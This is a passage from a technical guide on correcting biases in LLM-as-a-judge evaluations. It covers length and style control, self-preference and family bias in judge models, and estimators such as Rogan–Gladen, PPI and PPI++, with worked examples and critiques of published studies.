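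Developers can exploit a length correction. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler method, which averages the win rate for longer answers with the win rate for shorter ones, was far easier to exploit, and the same trick raised its result by 40.8 points.

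### Style control

The same regression works for formatting if it includes more features. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four to the Bradley–Terry model behind the Arena ranking: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. They entered each as a relative difference. For length, this is:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

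Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. After the adjustment for style, each model's rating describes how it would do against an opponent with the same style. In the first analysis, length had a far larger effect than formatting. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

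Style control on Arena changes the quantity being measured, from which answer visitors prefer to which they would prefer if both answers had the same style. It does not correct a model's errors, because Arena's votes come from people. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies style control to a model judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark and again finds that length is the strongest style factor.

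Style control is now routine. It has been the default view of Arena's ranking since May 2025, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses a version of it for Compar:IA, a similar French site. The analyst has to judge which features to include, and the effect of any omitted feature remains in the ratings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and the answer's emotional tone.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents train language models and asked people to compare the results in two rounds of voting. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161 without style control, but by only 1,095 to 1,094 with it.

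Huang and colleagues estimated the style coefficients separately for each round, using about 800 votes in the first and 1,100 in the second. The length coefficient rose from 0.17 to 0.39, compared with 0.25 in Arena's 2024 analysis, and the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain both changes, but the models had also changed between the rounds. Correcting the second round with the first round's length coefficient would have removed less than half of the estimated length effect.

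The uncertainty within a single round is also large. In the second round, the 95% interval for the length coefficient ran from 0.24 to 0.56. If two answers were equal except that one was a standard deviation longer, the longer one would therefore win between 56% and 64% of the votes. The correction is between 6 and 14 percentage points, and a ranking that reports only the corrected value omits that range.

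### Twenty-one correlations near zero

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, which included all five of Soumik's. On MT-Bench, they correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. The largest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest length bias in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001. They conclude that people who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts no longer need to emphasize length bias, but they warn against extending the result to other prompts or tasks.

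These values may come from how the data were pooled. Norman and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, and their definition of the measure does not specify how they coded the verdicts. Suppose answer X has 300 words, answer Y has 100, and the judge picks X both times.

| Order | First length minus second | Did the first answer win? | Did X win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | +200 | Yes | Yes |
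| Y first | −200 | No | Yes |

If the verdict records whether the first answer won, it changes together with the length difference, and the correlation is perfect. If it records whether X won, it is the same in both rows while the length difference changes sign, so the rows cancel and the correlation is zero however strongly the judge prefers long answers.

The correlations are small enough to give some reason to suspect cancellation. If the verdicts had nothing to do with length, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 pairs. All 21 values are below 0.011, and most are below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so the values are not independent, but it is still surprising that they are all so close to zero. An unbiased judge should also show some positive correlation if the longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be more complete.

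This does not prove that the verdicts were coded in the second way. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, and recalculating the correlations from them with an explicit coding would settle the question. Until then, the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared, and Soumik's pairs are better evidence that some judges still have it.

### Does a longer answer deserve its advantage?

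The main objection to regression is that it removes deserved credit along with the bias. The length coefficient includes the effects of everything that correlates with length, including completeness. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues likewise describe the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption.

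Suppose that in the earlier example with φ = 0.8, people also prefer longer answers, for good reasons, but less strongly than the judge does, with a coefficient of 0.3. When the evaluated model's answers are one standard deviation longer and otherwise equal, its win rate is 65% with the judge, 56% with people, and 50% after length control. Measured against people's preferences, the raw result is nine points too high and the corrected result is six points too low.

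A user with human votes on the same answers can do better by fitting the regression twice, once to the judge's verdicts and once to the human votes. The difference between the two coefficients, 0.5, is the judge's excess, and removing only that excess gives the correct 56%. This is the same calculation as subtracting the readers' 57% from the judges' markdown rates, but applied to ordinary answers. The human votes add uncertainty to the correction.

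Without human votes, removing the whole effect is still better than removing nothing, as long as people's coefficient is less than half the judge's. Length-controlled AlpacaEval correlates better with Arena's votes than the uncorrected version does, which suggests that this was true for GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4o chose markdown about as often as Soumik's two readers did, so removing its entire formatting preference would make its verdicts less like theirs.

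Matched pairs can also separate bias from quality, because the content stays the same while the length changes. But a single model wrote the padding in Soumik's pairs, and a judge might react differently to detail added by people or other models. Soumik also collected human choices only for formatting, so we don't know how much padding people would tolerate, or even prefer, in the 50 length pairs. We therefore can't yet use the length scores to measure how far judges' preference for padding exceeds people's.

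In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a design closer to what is needed, in which crowd workers, experts and language models compared the same deliberately flawed answers. Which group should serve as the reference depends on what is being measured. If the aim is to measure what ordinary users prefer, the crowd's preference for long answers should count. If the aim is to measure the share of correct answers, neither length nor formatting should earn credit in itself, and verified answers are a better reference than votes.

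In the second round of *RSI Arena*, one model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 after further training by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below. The gain may be real, since answers eight times as long can contain much more useful content, but it may also include a length effect that the regression failed to remove. To find out, Huang and colleagues would need votes on versions of the new answers that are shorter but contain the same information.

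## Separating self-preference from real differences in quality

If a judge scores its own answers above those of other models, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Swapping the order of two answers isolates position bias, but there is no equivalent test for self-preference, because a different author would have written a different answer. The user therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the judge, such as human scores, verified answers or the verdicts of other judges.

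Suppose a judge and a group of people score the same answers from 1 to 10.

| | Judge's own answers | Other models' answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 7.8 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| People | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Judge minus people | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The judge scores its own answers 0.8 higher than other models' answers, but people also prefer the judge's answers, by 0.4, so the adjusted bias is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This double difference removes the effects of both answer quality and the judge's severity. Comparing the judge's scores with people's scores on only the judge's own answers would give 0.3, which is too low because this judge is slightly severe and scores other models' answers 0.1 below people's scores.

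Early work often measured only the gap between a judge's scores for its own outputs and its scores for others'. Using this measure, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Some of that gap may have reflected real differences in quality.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, applies the double difference but uses other judges instead of people as the reference. The adjusted self-preference was 0.11 points for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest of the three judges, so simply comparing its scores with the other judges' could have hidden much of its self-preference. But the reference is only two other judges, so their errors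 strongly affect the estimate.

### A regression on human scores

The double difference assumes that one point on the human scale is worth one point on the judge's. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, relax this assumption with a linear regression. For judge j and an answer with human score S:

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j · S + γ_j · own + λ_F · family + η_d + error

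- α + δ_j sets the general level of the judge's scores and so absorbs its severity.
- β_j is the number of points by which the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one.
- γ_j is the self-bias. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for all others.
- λ_F is the family bias. "Family" is 1 for answers by other models from the judge's family.
- η_d allows for differences between criteria, such as helpfulness and conciseness.

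In the example above, a slope β of 0.5 would mean that quality explains 0.2 of the 0.8 points, leaving a self-bias of 0.6. With a slope of 1.5, quality would explain 0.6 points, leaving a self-bias of 0.2.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained raters score each one, and used the same nine models as judges. In the raw averages, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to favour their own answers. After adjusting for the raters' scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured its own answers, but Claude 2 hardly did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a clear bias towards their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. These effects were only about 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but a difference that small can determine which of two leading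 models ranks higher.

Random errors in the human scores flatten the estimated slope, so the regression can attribute part of a real difference in quality to self-bias. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), partly because most answers received top marks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models, so some of their apparent self-bias could be quality that the human scores didn't reflect. But the pattern changed little when Spiliopoulou and colleagues used scores from other language models as the reference, and almost not at all when they controlled for length.

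### Win rates and gold verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure self-preference in pairwise judging. They combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 into a "gold" verdict for each pair, and then calculated:

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

For example, Qwen2.5 72B undervalued its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B by 2.2 percentage points, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. Comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest self-preference by at least one of them, because Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of only 50.0%.

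The method assumes that the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. In a check on 100 pairs, the better model's win rate was 63% according to people and 66% according to the gold judges, although people and gold judges agreed on only 74 of the pairs. A three-point error in the gold judges' win rate would matter little for a judge with 20 points of self-preference, but it is larger than some of the effects Chen and colleagues report for large models.

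The measured self-preference also depends on the opponent, because the same bias on the logit scale shifts a win rate near 50% more than one near 90%. Two judges with the same bias can therefore have different self-preference scores.

Guessing is a more serious problem because it can look like self-preference. A judge that guesses gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers should win only 8% of the time, guessing alone produces 42 points of apparent self-preference. Chen and colleagues measured a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version, and conclude that larger models are less biased, but guessing could explain the smaller model's score.

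### The judge's wrong answers and other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate self-preference from guessing with a control they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

1. They select the questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a reference answer.
2. They record the probability that the judge prefers its own answer to the reference answer.
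3. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the reference, and record the probability again.
4. They subtract the second probability from the first.

If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, only four percentage points are self-preference. The other 36 are mistakes on questions that are hard for the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses a similar comparison as a ratio, which would be about 1.1 here.

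The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

| Judge | Dataset | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2 | −22.8 |

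Roytburg and colleagues report that 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappears on average, and about half of the results lose statistical significance. The reduction varies widely, however. The 89.6% figure matches the plain mean of the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summarisation, and negative results offset positive ones in that mean. For Qwen2.5 72B, 31% to 40% of the effect remained on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, though each figure comes from 50 questions or fewer.

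The control also reverses the conclusion about model size. On AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and gold verdicts from *Beyond the Surface*. Qwen2.5 0.5B had chosen its own losing answers almost exactly half the time, as a guessing judge would, and showed no self-preference after the control. The 14B and 32B versions still showed 9.2 and 11.9 points of self-preference. They made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors favoured their own answers.

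The weakness of this comparison is that one losing answer may be much worse than the other, even though both lose to the reference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent results with more random error. It is harder to check that two summaries are equally bad. On the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. This undermines the earlier finding, but such a large gap in the opposite direction may also mean that the substitutes were better summaries.

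Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compare answers of roughly equal quality, using only pairs whose average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They count how often a judge picks its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtract how often it picks an arbitrarily designated answer when other models wrote both. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. The differences ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

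Subtracting the second rate corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for a preference for a particular style. A judge that scores long answers higher and also writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. The quality scores are also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer.

### Hidden authors and false labels

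Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each model, 30 times, to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with the source of each selection hidden. The selections differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the source 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

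Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the other judges' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most other judges also scored its selections highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for each judge's severity and each model's quality, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same two scores. Self-preference then averaged 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

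With the two judges included, the estimate was 0.18. This may be because the regression has no slope term like the β in *Play Favorites*. A judge that gives everything a 5 or a 6 appears to overrate weak selections, including its own if they are weak. When Chae and colleagues allowed self-preference to differ between judges, the average for all ten was no longer significant, but the individual values varied widely, so a particular judge could still be biased.

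In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while its real source made no significant difference. Relative to unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" ones. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Correcting for the label with a fixed offset would therefore move the scores for some criteria in the wrong direction.

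Hiding which model wrote each answer did not remove self-preference in a medical test. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers. Part of this gap comes from the other judges, because each one that moves its own answer up pushes the rest down. If all eight did so equally, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 positions.

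Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 positions. This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' results, but a model name is a weaker cue than the words "your own" because a judge shown "Claude Sonnet 5" may not identify the name as its own.

The two blind experiments are also less contradictory than they seem, because the medical answers contained ordinary text, with all its cues to style and content, while the story selections did not. Ansari and colleagues compare judges only with one another. A model that gives weight to dosage details will tend both to include them and to reward them, and only clinicians' ratings could show whether this is a mistake. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier data on models choosing between texts, reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

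### Favour towards a model family

A judge can also favour answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of openly available models. One judge from each family compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with a tie counted as half a win.

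| Family | Support from its own judge | Mean support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers keeps differences in answer quality from being counted as self-preference. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would mix the two. That calculation gives 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, its results have a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

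Human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons did not explain the effect either. Adding them to a regression only raised the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. But two annotators had agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, so they could have missed a small difference in quality. Not every judge favours its own family. In a similar comparison in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen 72B gave its own family's feedback a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

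### Is familiar text the cause?

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token of a text. *Perplexity* is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a low value means the text was easy for the model to predict. In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges favour low-perplexity text, and that they favour their own answers because those answers have low perplexity for them.

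Awuni and colleagues found that answers from a judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. When they added this difference in predictability to their regression, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect. A clearly written answer might be both easier to predict and better.

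Rewriting the answers gives more direct evidence that wording affects self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity does not explain self-preference, because a judge's own story selections gained no advantage even though they should have been the most familiar to it. However, all the selections used sentences from the same list, which removed most of the differences in wording that perplexity measures. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary answers.

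### Hiding, excluding or subtracting

Hiding the author's identity is easy and requires no reference data. It keeps labels, which can enter a prompt by accident, from affecting the scores. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that model names in filenames shifted judges' scores for identical human-written texts, though not in a consistent direction. But hiding the author doesn't change the text itself, and the judges in *K-Bench* and in the medical test favoured their own work even without names. Having a third model rewrite all the answers removes more of the cues to authorship, but risks changing the answers' quality.

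Excluding judges from the evaluated model's family requires no human labels either, only enough judges from other families. The difficulty is that each evaluated model then has a different set of judges. Suppose judges A, B and C give equally good answers average scores of 8, 7 and 6. Without its own judge, model A scores 6.5 and model C scores 7.5, although the two are equally good. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, identifies this problem and fits a model of the form:

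score = quality of the evaluated model + general level of the judge's scores + error

The fit uses every judge's scores for every model, including models from the judge's own family, so it removes differences in severity but only dilutes self-preference. A user can remove both by estimating severity from answers by models outside all the judges' families, correcting for it, and then excluding the scores judges gave to models from their own family.

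Subtracting an estimated offset is the only one of these remedies that is a correction in the metrological sense. In the opening example, subtracting 0.4 from the judge's 7.8 gives 7.4, which restores the 0.4-point gap that people saw. The user needs human scores or verified answers for both the judge's own outputs and those of other models. If the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of one point, 100 answers of each kind give:

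√(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14

The correction is then 0.4 with a standard uncertainty of 0.14. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.05 would take about 800 answers of each kind. Later sections cover general methods for using such labels and panels of judges as an alternative.

There is little evidence yet that an offset holds on new items. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting it from scores for new outputs with similar characteristics, but they do not report a test of this. Awuni and colleagues come closest to providing one, because they set aside 62 of their 194 prompts in advance. The family effect was 6.2 points on the held-out prompts, and the overall figure implies about 6.9 points on the other 132. Subtracting 6.9 points would have overcorrected the average held-out effect by only about 0.7 points, although the 95% interval for that effect ran from 3.9 to 8.6 points.

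Those new prompts came from the same three collections as the rest. When Awuni and colleagues separated the collections, the effect was 3.9 points on WildBench and 7.7 on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval combined. Applying an offset estimated from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval to WildBench would have left a bias about as large as the original, in the opposite direction. *CompanionBench* also reports a larger bias towards models from the same vendor in Chinese (0.28) than in English (0.21).

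## Correcting scores against human labels

Each correction so far deals with one bias. A user who only needs the right total can correct all of a judge's errors together, without knowing their causes. People label a sample of the answers, and the user counts how often the judge's verdicts differ from those labels. The counts include errors caused by length, formatting and self-preference, and any that nobody has thought to look for.

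The method comes from epidemiologists, who use it to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. A judge that labels answers "correct" or "incorrect" makes the same two kinds of error.

### Two error rates and a formula

A judge's *sensitivity*, q1, is the share of answers humans labeled correct that the judge also labels correct. Its *specificity*, q0, is the share of answers humans labeled incorrect that the judge also labels incorrect.

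Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the evaluated model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge accepts 630 of the 700 correct answers and 90 of the 300 incorrect ones, 720 in all. If θ is the true share of correct answers and p is the share that the judge accepts, then:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, named after the two researchers who published it for screening tests in 1978:

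θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70, which is the true share. The table shows what the same judge would report for three models.

| True share correct | Share the judge accepts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.48 | +0.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

The error changes size and even sign, so no fixed offset could correct all three scores. But it is predictable, because the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. The judge therefore tends to score weak models too high and strong models too low. At a true share of 0.75, the two kinds of error cancel. Someone who tested the judge on a model near that level would find almost no bias, even though about 15% of the verdicts were wrong. Partial cancellation also occurs in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*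 (2026), a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but together they changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is *Youden's J*, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. J is also the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between models. The models with true shares of 0.7 and 0.9 are 20 points apart, but the judge puts them only 12 points apart because J is 0.6. Dividing by J restores the difference but also magnifies random errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

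### The uncertainty of a corrected score

In practice, the user has to estimate the error rates. Suppose the judge accepts 72% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. People label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and call 140 correct and 60 incorrect. The judge accepts 126 of the 140 and rejects 42 of the 60, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and its estimated specificity is 0.7. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is again 0.70.

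Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of this estimate, which includes the uncertainty of both error rates:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Here n is the number of unlabelled answers (1,000), and m0 and m1 are the numbers of answers that people labelled incorrect (60) and correct (140). The three terms in the brackets are 0.00020, 0.00032 and 0.00032. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives 0.0023, so the standard uncertainty is 0.048 and the 95% interval is 0.70 ± 0.094. Three quarters of the variance comes from the human labels, so even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the interval would still be ±0.082.

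The uncorrected result would be 0.72 ± 0.028. This interval is much narrower because it accounts only for the random choice of questions, not for the judge's bias. It happens to contain 0.70, but for a model with a true share of 0.30 it would run from 0.45 to 0.51. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates at 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

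However, the 200 human labels alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected score. People marked 140 of the 200 answers correct, which gives 0.70 ± 0.064, compared with ±0.094 for the corrected score. Without the judge, the user would need only 91 human labels to get ±0.094. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and ignores that 70% of a random sample of answers were correct.

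### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels more directly. It takes the judge's score on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge was too generous on the labelled ones:

PPI = judge's share on the 1,000 − (judge's share on the 200 − people's share on the 200)

The judge accepted 126 + 18 = 144 of the 200 labelled answers, or 72%, and people accepted 70%. The correction subtracts this difference of 0.02 from the judge's score, as the cook subtracts 20 g from the scale's reading. The estimate is therefore 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, with an interval of ±0.062.

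A refinement called PPI++ lets the user decide how much to rely on the judge, through a weight λ:

PPI++ = people's share on the 200 + λ · (judge's share on the 1,000 − judge's share on the 200)

With λ = 0 the judge is ignored, and with λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The reason is that the same bias is in both of the judge's shares, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The choice of λ affects only the uncertainty. With m labelled answers, the best value is:

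λ = n/(n + m) · (covariance of verdicts and labels) / (variance of verdicts)

In the example this is 0.52, and the interval shrinks to ±0.053. The table compares the methods. Its last column shows how each estimate would change if the judge had accepted 75% of the 1,000 answers instead of 72%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate if the judge accepts 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 0.72 | ±0.028, omits the bias | 0.75 |
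| Rogan–Gladen | 0.70 | ±0.094 | 0.75 |
| Human labels alone | 0.70 | ±0.064 | 0.70 |
| PPI | 0.70 | ±0.062 | 0.73 |
| PPI++ | 0.70 | ±0.053 | 0.716 |

If the judge's score rises by three points, the Rogan–Gladen estimate rises by five, because the formula divides by 0.6, while the PPI++ estimate rises by only 1.6. With the best λ, PPI++ is equivalent to a weighted average of the estimate from human labels alone (weight 69%) and the Rogan–Gladen estimate (weight 31%), where the weights reflect the precision of each. The judge's 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 91 more human labels would.

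Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts when the samples are large and come from the same source. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

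### When the judge makes the estimate worse

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 even in the most favourable case, with unlimited verdicts and a true share of one half. If both are 0.9, the true share must lie between 0.17 and 0.83.

They then measured seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena that involved Alpaca-13B, an old model. No judge was accurate enough for its corrected scores to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 10% of the Arena votes as labels, the correction reduced the bias for all six evaluated models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide, and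 counting those votes alone would have given a better estimate.

Chen and colleagues used more recent Arena data. They took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model, used a random 10% of the votes as labels, and tried GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The average 90% interval was 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, almost the whole range of possible win rates. It was 0.35 to 0.44 wide for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. The uncorrected interval was narrower, but for some combinations of judge and model it never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

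The comparison has no baseline that uses only the human labels. Ten per cent of the data is only 41 to 49 votes. For that many votes and a win rate near one half, the usual formula gives a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, which is slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The experiment therefore shows that PPI++ is far better than Rogan–Gladen with weak judges, but not that adding those judges improves on the human labels alone.

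Setting λ to zero would always keep PPI++ from doing harm, but the user has to estimate λ, and a poor estimate adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that PPI++ beats the labels alone only if verdicts and labels are correlated strongly enough for the number of labels. For normally distributed scores and m labels, the correlation must be at least 1/√(m − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.15 for 49. The judge in the worked example is well above the limit, with a correlation of 0.61. Both judges in the comparison of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B had a correlation of about 0.14, right at the limit, though the rule is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels.

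Plain PPI has no such safeguard, because it always gives the judge full weight. At a true share of 0.7, its estimate is worse than one from the labels alone when the judge disagrees with people on more than about 21% of answers, even if the judge is right on average.

Correction is sometimes possible even when J is low. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 language models that judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school pupils. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so J was about 0.2, and dividing by it would multiply random errors by five. The project's research paper, *Beyond Consensus* (2025), instead fits a regression to human labels to model each judge's bias. This reduced the largest error from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2. But the labels took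 about 200 hours of work and covered feedback from only six models, so calibrating on five left one for each test.

### Rare labels and impossible results

A large set of labels can still contain too few of one kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the estimate of specificity for the MovieLens catalogue depended on only three titles that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. On an Amazon catalogue, the same correction gave plausible rates of 44% to 65%.

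*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a judge checked conversations with automated agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, although people confirmed 23. If the judge flags nothing, p is zero and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the error rates. PPI++ would return the human result, because the judge's two shares would both be zero, but that helps only if people have reviewed a random sample.

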